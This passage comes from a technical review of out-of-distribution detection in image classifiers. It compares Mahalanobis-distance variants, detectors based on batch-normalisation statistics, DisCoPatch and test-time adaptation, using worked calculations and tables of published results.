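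Haroush and colleagues found that MobileNet-V2, a small convolutional network, took 12.4 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor. Computing the scores for all its convolutional layers added 11.6 milliseconds with MaSF, 28.7 with Mahalanobis distance and 393.6 with the ten orders of Gram matrix. The MaSF time excludes looking up p-values, and the Mahalanobis time excludes the extra passes needed to change the image, so both methods would take longer in deployment.

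### Too many covariances for too few images

A layer with 512 channels has 512 means but $512\cdot 513/2 = 131{,}328$ distinct entries in its covariance matrix. Separate matrices for 100 classes would have about 13 million. The Gram detector doesn't invert a matrix, but it can also need a lot of storage. With ten classes and ten orders, storing the minimum and maximum for every pair of channels takes about 26 million numbers for that one layer. Storing them for row sums instead takes about 102,000.

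Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to errors in the estimated covariance because it divides by the estimated variance in every direction. With limited data, some variances are underestimated by chance, so deviations in those directions count too much. For example, if 2,000 independent features all have a true variance of 1 and the covariance matrix is estimated from 5,000 images, the estimated variances along its principal directions range from about 0.14 to 2.7. A deviation along the direction with the smallest estimate then counts about seven times as much as it should.

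New normal images therefore have larger distances than training images, on average. For $n$ training images and $d$ Gaussian features, the average squared distance is larger for new images by a factor of $(n+1)/(n-d-2)$. The table applies this formula to several layers.

| Channels | Images per matrix | Distinct entries | Squared distance, new images relative to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
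| 512 | 50,000 | 131,328 | 1.01 |
| 512 | 5,000 | 131,328 | 1.11 |
| 512 | 500 | 131,328 | No inverse exists |
| 128 | 500 | 8,256 | 1.35 |

The 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class vary in at most 499 independent directions around their mean, so a 512-channel covariance matrix estimated from them has zero variance in at least 13 directions. Almost any new image deviates slightly in those directions, whether or not it is in-distribution. The Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance, so a variance of zero makes it undefined and a tiny variance makes it enormous.

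Haroush and colleagues saw this happen when they used Mahalanobis distance in their framework. They measured the distance over channel means in each layer, turned it into a p-value and combined the layers' p-values with Fisher's rule. They also tried keeping only a random quarter of the channels, which was the best of the sampling rates they tested. The first three rows of the table give detection rates for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100.

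| Test images | Shared covariance, all channels | Shared covariance, a quarter | Separate covariances, all channels | Separate covariances, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.9% | 36.0% | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 87.6% | 88.4% | 0.0% | 82.9% |
| LSUN | 90.1% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 82.8% |
| Average of 18 cases | 86.7% | 88.2% | 74.2% | 87.5% |

A detection rate of exactly zero suggests that normal and OOD images all received the smallest possible p-value, so no threshold could flag any OOD images while keeping false alarms at 5%. Sampling a quarter of the channels reduces a 512-channel layer to 128, few enough to estimate the covariance from 500 images. The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 still caught 47.6% to 84.6% of OOD images with separate covariances, probably because most of its convolutions have far fewer channels.

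With enough images per class, using a separate matrix for each class can help a little. For the two networks trained on CIFAR-10, this raised detection of LSUN scenes from 97.3% to 98.7% and from 95.9% to 97.9%, but lowered detection of house numbers from 90.1% to 83.1% and from 67.4% to 64.8%.

The same paper also tests a detector that ignores covariances. It uses the same channel means and the same rule across layers, but combines the channels' separate p-values with the Simes rule, and it averaged 91.1% over the 18 cases. Mahalanobis distance with a shared full covariance matrix averaged 86.7%, or 88.2% with sampled channels, so accounting for correlation lowered the average on these far shifts. Haroush and colleagues also report that their shared-matrix version beat the original Mahalanobis detector by 2.8 points, but that figure uses a baseline of 83.9%. Their main comparison gives the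 original detector 86.1%, which would reduce the gain to less than a point.

Maciejewski and colleagues studied the estimation error by varying the number of training points in their simulation with 2,000 uncorrelated features. The t statistic comparing the distances of OOD points with those of new normal points was 39 with 5,000 training points and 154 with 50,000. They conclude that near-OOD images can't be distinguished when the training set is small.

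The t statistics exaggerate the benefit of more data, because the simulation used as many test points as training points, and a t statistic grows with the number of test points. If the distances are roughly Gaussian, the two values correspond to AUROCs of about 71% and 75%. A perfectly known covariance matrix would give about 76%. Estimation error therefore has a limited effect when there are two or three times as many images as features, but it makes the detector useless when the numbers are about equal. In another of their simulations, with 2,000 features and 1,000 training points in each of two classes, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC near 50%, while a method that compares the local density around a point with the density around its neighbours stayed above 80%.

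### When a simpler distance wins

Maciejewski and colleagues also tested two real networks, a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 with 1,664 features trained on CIFAR-100. They used only the channel means of the last convolutional layer. Each of their four distances measures how far an image lies from the nearest class mean. Euclidean distance weights every channel equally, standardised Euclidean distance divides by each channel's variance within the class, and the other two use full covariance matrices. The table gives the AUROCs.

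| Training and test data | Euclidean | Standardised Euclidean | Shared covariance | Separate covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |

On both near shifts, Euclidean distance does best and the shared covariance matrix does worst. Every column uses class means, so the difference comes from the covariances, which make detection worse here. The order is different on noise images. With the ResNet-101, both covariance versions detected all of them, while Euclidean distance detected 97.1% and standardised Euclidean distance only 45.9%. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that no version is best in general.

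They blame errors in estimating the matrix, but this can't be the whole explanation. The shared matrix comes from 50,000 images, about 24 for each feature in the ResNet-101, so its estimate should be fairly good. The separate matrices for CIFAR-10 have only 5,000 images each and still do better. The weighting is a more likely cause. Mahalanobis distance rescales all 2,048 directions to have equal influence, including many that may have nothing to do with objects. If the classes differ mainly in a few directions with large values, Euclidean distance gives those directions more weight, so the other directions affect it less.

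### Subtracting the distance to the average image

The relative Mahalanobis distance tries to remove the influence of uninformative directions. Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed it in *A simple fix to Mahalanobis distance for improving near-OOD detection* (2021). According to Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, the method fits one more Gaussian to all training images together, ignoring class. If $M_c(x)$ is the squared distance to class $c$ and $M_0(x)$ the squared distance to this pooled Gaussian, the score is

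$$R(x) = \min_c M_c(x) - M_0(x).$$

In a direction where the classes don't differ, the class mean equals the pooled mean and the two variances are the same, so the terms cancel. Suppose the classes differ in only 50 of 2,048 independent directions. On normal images, ordinary variation in the other 1,998 directions gives the class distance a standard deviation of about 63. The subtraction removes this variation, so a new class that raises the distance by 50 in the informative directions is much easier to notice.

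The subtraction also makes the method miss some outliers. An image that is extreme only in a direction where the classes do not differ is far from every class and equally far from the pooled Gaussian, so the difference is close to zero. The method is therefore better at detecting new classes than changes in image quality.

### Mahalanobis++: removing the length of the feature vector

Müller and Hein explain that, by the time of their paper, most users of the Mahalanobis detector had stopped combining layers and used only the features that enter the final classification layer. On ImageNet, this version worked very well with some networks and badly with others of similar accuracy. A Swin transformer with 87.1% accuracy missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a test set of new classes cleaned of images that show ImageNet classes. A vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy missed only 31.3%.

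They traced the difference to the length, or norm, of the feature vector. If 1,024 features were independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the length would be about 32 and rarely differ from that by more than 5%. The Swin transformer's feature lengths varied much more than its fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between classes.

This variation makes the shared covariance matrix unreliable. Suppose one class has a variance of 1 in every direction and another has a variance of 9 because its feature vectors are three times as long. With equal numbers of images, the shared variance is 5. Normal images of the long-vector class then have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.8 per feature. An image of a new object that lies two of the short-vector class's standard deviations from that class's mean in every direction has a distance of only 0.8 per feature, so the detector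 rates it as more normal.

These detectors can miss OOD images with short feature vectors. A plain-coloured picture activates few features, so its feature vector is close to zero. If each class mean is half a standard deviation from zero in each of 1,000 features, the picture's squared distance from each class mean is about 250, while normal images average 1,000. Müller and Hein found that short vectors in the Swin transformer got low anomaly scores whether the images were normal or OOD, and that artificially lengthening the vectors of OOD images made them easier to detect.

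The fix is to divide every feature vector by its length,

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2},$$

before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distance of a new image. Müller and Hein checked that the data then fit the model better. A measure of how far the class variances deviate from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for the Swin transformer. False alarms also spread more evenly, with wrongly flagged images coming from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634. If false alarms were independent of class, they would come from roughly 900.

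The table gives detection rates at 5% false alarms, converted from the miss rates reported in the paper. SSB-hard is another set of new classes that is difficult for existing detectors. The last two columns are averages over five OOD collections, three of which are classed as far shifts in the OpenOOD benchmark.

| Detector | Swin, NINCO | Swin, SSB-hard | Swin, five sets | 44 networks, five sets |
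|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 18.6% | 58.4% | 57.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 51.8% | 26.0% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 68.7% | 38.0% | 73.3% | 65.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 65.6% | 37.5% | 69.4% | 61.1% |

Subtracting the pooled distance helps this network, especially on new classes, but the average gain across 44 networks is under one point. Normalising the features adds 7.6 points on average, and 10.9 on NINCO alone. Once the features are normalised, subtracting the pooled distance no longer helps on average.

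Normalisation also fixed the failures on simple artificial images. Müller and Hein used 17 kinds of noise and counted the Mahalanobis detector as failing on a kind if it missed at least 10% of those images. Without normalisation, the detector failed on 10 kinds with the Swin transformer and on 14 with a transformer trained on captioned images, but with normalisation it failed on none.

Detection got worse for three of the 44 networks. Two are vision transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation, whose feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian predicts. The third is a ResNet-50, where detection fell from 50.5% to 48.0%. The deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 gained 2.4 and 6.1 points. So these convolutional networks, which use batch normalisation, benefit less consistently than the overall average suggests.

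In the ImageNet tests by Lee, Yang and colleagues, image corruption pushed the ordinary Mahalanobis detector below chance. Normalisation, which divides the feature vector by its length, cancels a corruption that scales all features equally, but one that changes their proportions still moves the features of familiar objects away from their class means.

### How much comes from better features

The networks with the best scores in Müller and Hein were also trained on more images. Many were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories, before being trained on the usual thousand classes. The paper includes four networks both with and without this pretraining, so comparing the two versions can roughly separate the effect of the features from that of the detector. The table shows average detection rates over the five OOD collections.

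| Network | Without extra training, Mahalanobis | Without extra training, Mahalanobis++ | With extra training, Mahalanobis | With extra training, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.8% | 55.4% | 66.4% | 75.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 53.7% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| DeiT3-B | 48.5% | 53.3% | 60.2% | 67.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 52.1% | 59.9% | 58.4% | 73.3% |

The extra pretraining raises the ordinary Mahalanobis detector's score by 15 points on average, about twice the gain from normalisation in the networks without it. For the Swin transformer, normalisation gives the larger gain, and most of the benefit of pretraining appears only after normalisation.

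The gap is wider still on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis++ detected an average of 81.4% of inputs from six OOD collections with a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but 27.1% with a ResNet-18 and 25.5% with a ResNet-34. Without normalisation, the figures were 74.5%, 20.5% and 23.4%. The networks differ in design as well as training, so the gap can't be attributed to pretraining alone. But the choice between the transformer and a ResNet changed the detection rate by more than 50 percentage points, compared with two to seven for normalisation.

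The covariance matrix probably still contributes on ImageNet, where about 1.3 million training images make it easy to estimate a shared matrix for a thousand or so features. Mahalanobis++ caught 65.1% of out-of-distribution images on average over the 44 networks, compared with 51.1% for a nearest-neighbour detector that also works on normalised features but has no covariance matrix. The nearest-neighbour detector doesn't use class means either, so the covariance matrix may not account for the whole difference. Comparing Mahalanobis++ with Euclidean distance to the class means of normalised features would isolate the matrix's effect.

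SSB-hard takes its images from ImageNet-21k categories outside the standard thousand, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k may already have learned features for objects that the test treats as unfamiliar. Its detection rate on those objects is therefore weaker evidence of how well it would detect objects missing from both training sets.

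## Reading the statistics of the test batch instead

The Mahalanobis and Gram detectors take more measurements from a single image, but a detector can also pool several images. When 25 photographs come from the same unfamiliar camera, averaging over them mostly cancels the differences between scenes and preserves any shift that all 25 share.

### How detection improves with batch size

Measure one channel's image means in units of their standard deviation across normal images, and suppose that images from a new source average 0.2 higher. The mean of $n$ independent images has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so the shift is $d = 0.2\sqrt n$ standard deviations of the batch mean. For Gaussian values with the same spread in both groups,

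$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The table also gives the AUROC for a detector that scores the absolute difference, which doesn't require knowing the direction of the shift. The last column assumes a known direction.

| Images in the batch | $d$ | AUROC, direction known | AUROC, direction unknown | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 56% | 51% | 7% |
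| 25 | 1 | 76% | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 2 | 92% | 86% | 64% |
| 400 | 4 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99% |

These figures compare whole batches, not single images. A detector that combines many channels can work with far fewer images. Neural Mean Discrepancy, for example, separated images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 using batches of four.

The calculation requires independent images, but consecutive video frames are strongly dependent. Even if the channel means of any two images in a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the mean of 100 images varies as much as the mean of nine independent ones, and the AUROC drops from 92% to 67%.

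Normal batches can also differ because of their mix of classes. In the earlier example, a channel averages −1 on cats and +1 on dogs. A source that supplies 60% dogs and 40% cats gives that channel a mean of 0.2, which produces the shift in the table without any unfamiliar images. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) illustrates this with two samples from the training domain. Their features matched before normalisation but moved apart when each sample was normalised with its own batch statistics.

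### Differences that no batch size reveals

Pooling images lets us measure the variance between image means, which a single image can't provide. In the two-class example, foxes averaged 0, the same as the pooled mean of cats and dogs. But the fox means have a variance of 0.04, compared with 1.04 for cats and dogs together, so a batch of foxes is unusually uniform. A batch of cats is just as uniform, so low variance doesn't prove that a class is new.

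Adding images to the batch doesn't help when the new data match every measured moment, because the batch averages then converge to the stored values. This happens, for example, with the two channels whose signs always agree in the training data and always differ in the new data.

The images that Yin and colleagues optimised are harder to detect from their batch statistics, because optimisation brings those statistics close to the stored ones in every layer.

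### Batches that mix familiar and unfamiliar images

If a tenth of the images in a batch are unfamiliar, the batch mean moves by only a tenth of the shift. For a batch of 100, $d$ falls from 2 to 0.2 and the AUROC from 92% to 56%, the same as for a single image. Because $d$ grows with the square root of the batch size, restoring the AUROC to 92% takes a batch of 10,000 images with the same share of unfamiliar ones. Even then, the alarm doesn't identify which images are unfamiliar.

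In a network that normalises with batch statistics, unfamiliar images also change the normalised values of the familiar ones. Suppose the stored mean is 0, the stored standard deviation is 1, and 10 of 100 images have a value of 5. Ignoring variation within images, the batch mean rises to 0.5 and the batch standard deviation to about 1.8. A familiar image with a value of 0 is then normalised to −0.28 instead of 0, so its anomaly score depends partly on the other images in the batch.

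### Likelihoods under stored and batch statistics

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) applied the idea to generative models that assign a likelihood to each image. A model trained on CIFAR-10 can give images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, even though unfamiliar images should have low likelihoods. Song and colleagues computed the likelihoods once with stored statistics and once with batch statistics.

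The table shows their results for RealNVP, a model that converts images into Gaussian noise through reversible steps. The unit is bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel value using the model. More bits mean a lower likelihood.

| Training data | Test images | Stored statistics | Batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |
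| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |

With batch statistics, the model uses more than 8 bits per pixel value to encode house numbers, which is more than the uncompressed images take. Its likelihoods for familiar images hardly change.

A small example in the paper shows how this can happen. The training values are −1 and +1 in equal numbers, with a variance of 1, and the new values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, with a variance of 1/12. Batch normalisation leaves the new values unchanged when it uses stored statistics, but stretches them by a factor of about 3.5, to a variance of 1, when it uses batch statistics. The model assigns its highest density to values near zero, so stretching lowers the average log-likelihood from −1.92 to −2.38.

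The training data have an average of −2.84, so the new data remain more likely than the training data in both modes. Only the change between modes distinguishes them, and it comes from the mismatch between batch and stored statistics that simpler detectors measure directly. If a batch has the stored mean and variance in every channel of every layer, both modes compute the same output, and the difference is zero whatever the images show.

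To score individual images, Song and colleagues put each test image into batches of 64 that mixed test and training images. They compared each image's average likelihood in batches with 10% test images and in batches with 90%. The next table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, including a comparison of stored statistics with more diluted batches. PixelCNN++ predicts an image one pixel at a time.

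| Model and test images | Likelihood alone | 15% test images | 30% test images | 90% test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP, SVHN | 7% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| RealNVP, ImageNet | 51% | 74% | 92% | 98% |
| PixelCNN++, SVHN | 10% | 76% | 95% | 99% |
| PixelCNN++, ImageNet | 51% | 62% | 74% | 89% |

Song and colleagues say that the method works well even with 15% test images. This is true for house numbers with RealNVP, but the two ImageNet results are much weaker, as expected from the dilution argument.

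The high figures also depend on knowing which images belong together. In the 90% column, about 57 of the 64 images in a batch come from the same source as the image being scored. Someone with a mixed stream of images can't build such batches without first separating the sources. Song and colleagues expect the method to find unfamiliar images even when they are a small share of the test images, but did not test it on a mixed stream.

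### DisCoPatch: one image as a batch of patches

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) avoids mixed batches by cutting one image into patches and using the patches as the batch. Its detector is a separate network that needs no class labels or real OOD images for training.

Training uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a patch into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the patch from that code. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real patches from these reconstructions and from patches that the decoder makes from random codes. The autoencoder learns to make its patches harder to distinguish from real ones. Reconstructions usually lack fine detail, while generated images often have abnormal fine detail, so the discriminator learns to detect too little and too much of it.

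Only the discriminator is used after training. It takes 64 random 64×64-pixel patches from a 256×256-pixel image, normalises them with their joint statistics, and averages their scores. A custom layer normalises each image's patches separately, so the network can process several images at once. The table compares the discriminator's AUROCs with the best result from the paper's other detectors, with ImageNet as the familiar data in every case.

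| Test images | Type of shift | DisCoPatch | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 95.8% | 89.4% |
| NINCO | Near | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Textures | Far | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted ImageNet images) | Covariate | 97.2% | 91.3% |

The near-shift average is about 95%. For covariate shift, the paper's abstract gives 95.5%, but its tables give 97.2%. The lead on NINCO depends on the measure, because one competitor has a better FPR95 there (28.9% compared with 39.0%).

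More patches help only up to a point. The near-shift AUROC rises from 90.3% with four patches to 94.3% with 16 and 95.1% with 64, but going to 512 adds only another 0.2 points. Sixteen patches would cover the whole image if they didn't overlap, so further patches mostly repeat the same pixels, whereas more images would add new ones.

The supplement to *DisCoPatch* also compares normalisation methods. With instance normalisation, which computes separate statistics for each channel of each patch, the AUROC was 92.8% on near shifts and 86.2% on covariate shift. Pooling the patches raised the AUROC to 95.1% and 97.2%, respectively. Joint statistics therefore greatly improve the detection of corruption, but a discriminator trained without them already does well on new classes.

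It is less clear whether the detector responds to new classes themselves. SSB-hard is difficult for most detectors because its classes are similar to ImageNet's, yet DisCoPatch scores higher on it than on NINCO or OpenImage-O. Its discriminator is trained on fine texture, so it may be responding partly to how each dataset's images were collected and processed, the problem Ahmed and Courville identified in other benchmarks. Testing it on held-out ImageNet classes would help separate the two explanations.

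The results for corrupted images raise a similar question. The AUROC for detecting JPEG compression falls from 83.6% to 78.1% as the compression gets stronger. If the discriminator were responding only to compression, the AUROC would more likely rise. All images are resized to 256 by 256 pixels, so differences in the original file sizes could also leave traces. A control set of uncorrupted images, saved and resized in the same way as the corrupted ones, would show how much this matters.

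### What the ablation says about stored statistics

Caetano and colleagues tested the role of batch statistics by training a version of the discriminator on whole images and changing only the statistics used at test time. The AUROCs are below.

| Statistics used | Near shift | Far shift |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 38.4% | 34.5% |
| Batch of 1 | 64.9% | 70.9% |
| Batch of 16 | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| Batch of 32 | 95.7% | 93.4% |
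| Batch of 64 | 99.3% | 96.1% |
| Batch of 256 | 100.0% | 98.1% |

Every batch in this experiment contained only in-distribution images or only OOD images. The 95.7% therefore measures how well the network can classify images when 32 from the same group share their statistics, not how well it can pick out one unfamiliar image among 31 familiar ones. Only the batch of one tests single images, and its near-shift AUROC is 64.9%.

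Pooling alone could explain most of the improvement. An AUROC of 64.9% corresponds to two groups whose mean scores are 0.54 standard deviations apart. Averaging independent scores with that separation would give an AUROC of about 94% for 16 images and 98% for 32, slightly higher than the experiment found.

Caetano and colleagues conclude that the stored statistics are ineffective for separating in-distribution from OOD images. Their experiment supports this for their discriminator, but not for an ordinary classifier. During training, real, reconstructed and generated images pass through the discriminator in separate batches. If the network updates its stored statistics on every pass, real images contribute only about a third of them. A classifier's stored statistics come entirely from real training images.

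The experiment also uses the stored statistics only to normalise the images, and takes the discriminator's output as the score. A detector such as Neural Mean Discrepancy instead compares channel means with the stored values, so the 38.4% figure does not measure how well that comparison works.

DisCoPatch qualifies the claim that batch-normalisation statistics miss near shifts. The claim applies to detectors that compare a classifier's channels, one at a time, with stored values. DisCoPatch's discriminator can't make this comparison because normalising with batch statistics sets every channel's mean to 0 and variance to 1. It has to use information that normalisation preserves, such as correlations between channels, the shape of their distributions and the arrangement of values within a patch. It can do so because it was trained to separate real images from close imitations.

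### Why adaptation has to wait for detection

Test-time adaptation changes a network during use to suit new images. The simplest version replaces the stored statistics with those of the test batch, which often improves accuracy on noisy images. But it also removes the mismatch that a detector measures, just as training mode does.

Updating the statistics gradually only delays the loss of the difference between the original and test statistics. If each new batch contributes 10% to the running mean, only 12% of the original difference remains after 20 batches from the same unfamiliar source. A detector therefore has to compare the statistics before the network adapts, and it needs an unchanged copy of the original ones.

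Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, follow this order in a method for finding unfamiliar objects in street scenes and similar images. For each image, they compute the divergence $d$ defined earlier between its statistics and the stored ones, add it up over the normalised layers, and convert the total into a probability $p$ that the image comes from a new environment. The new mean is then

$$\hat\mu = p\,\mu_{\text{image}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{stored}},$$

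and the variance follows the same rule. If $p$ is 0.8, a channel with a stored mean of 0 and an image mean of 3 gets a new mean of 2.4. The network returns to its original parameters before the next image, so adaptation to one image doesn't affect the next comparison.

After this correction, a second stage detects unfamiliar objects at the pixel level. Gao and colleagues warn that completely replacing the statistics can make OOD detection worse on images from familiar environments, because a small test batch estimates them inaccurately. They also warn that adaptation methods that train the network to be more confident often lower the anomaly scores of new classes.

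Some methods compare new batches with statistics that have already adapted. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023) detects a change of environment from the divergence between running statistics and the incoming batch. This is useful for detecting when a car drives from sunshine into fog. But once the running statistics have adapted to the fog, the method treats more fog as normal and flags a return to sunshine, even though the network was trained on sunny images.

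*DomainAdaptor* (2023) compares the shift in a batch's statistics with the spread within the batch. If the stored statistics are closer to the batch statistics than single images are, the method treats the training and test environments as similar and gives the stored statistics more weight. The rule needs no training images, but it measures only the size of a shift, not whether chance could explain it. For example, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations is much smaller than the typical distance of 0.8 between an image and its batch mean, but a batch of 100 images is often enough to detect it.

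Streams with new classes make the combination harder to test. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) varied the number of unfamiliar images from 25% to 175% of the number of familiar ones. The AUROC of STAMP, an existing method, dropped significantly when unfamiliar images were rare. A benchmark with equal numbers of both can therefore overstate how well a method will work in ordinary use.

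*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) found that inserting up to three batches of entirely unfamiliar images between familiar ones caused only minor declines in accuracy and detection. But the network also became more confident about the unfamiliar images as it adapted, which could make confidence-based detectors less reliable. It is unclear from the experiment whether normalisation or the other updates kept the results stable.

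### How far to trust a small batch

Replacing the stored statistics assumes a large batch of independent images, as Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, point out. They propose mixing stored and batch statistics, with a different weight for each layer. Kimura (2025), in *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics*, derives the best weight for a channel's mean. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the stored mean, $\Delta$ the true shift, $\sigma^2$ the variance between new images and $m$ their number. If the training set is very large and the values are not skewed, the expected squared error and the best weight are

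$$E(\lambda) = \lambda^2\Delta^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{m}, \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2/m}{\Delta^2+\sigma^2/m}.$$

The first term of the error comes from the outdated stored mean, and the second from noise in the test-batch mean. For the shift of 0.2 standard deviations, keeping the stored mean gives an error of 0.2 standard deviations at any batch size. The table shows the root-mean-square errors of the alternatives, also in standard deviations.

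| Images in the batch | Best weight on the stored mean | Error of the batch mean alone | Error of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Fully replacing the old mean with the mean from a single test image makes the error five times as large as keeping the old mean. With 25 images, the two choices give equal error, and the AUROC for detecting the shift is 76%. Both the error comparison and the AUROC depend on the ratio of shift to noise, $d$, which also determines $\lambda^* = 1/(1+d^2)$.

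The formula requires the true shift, which nobody knows in advance, and estimating it from the same batch is unreliable. With 25 normal images and no shift, the squared difference between the batch mean and the stored mean averages 0.04. Mistaking that for a real shift of 0.2 would give the stored mean a weight of 50%, when the best weight is 100%.

Thresholds that assume a Gaussian distribution are less reliable for skewed channels. If the image means in a channel have an exponential distribution, for example, a threshold meant to wrongly flag 0.1% of in-distribution batches of 25 flags nearly 0.4%. Kimura adds a correction for skewness but notes that it becomes less accurate in the tails, where thresholds for rare false alarms lie, and recommends the saddlepoint approximation there. The paper contains no experiments, and its analysis covers only means.

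The analysis also assumes independent values, so $m$ should be the number of images, not the number of grid positions across them. Suppose a channel has 1,024 positions per image and a stored variance of 1, of which 0.1 is variance between image means. Treating all 25,600 values in a batch of 25 images as independent gives the batch mean a standard error of about 0.006. The variation between images alone gives a standard error of 0.063, ten times as large, so a detector that used the smaller figure would flag most normal batches.
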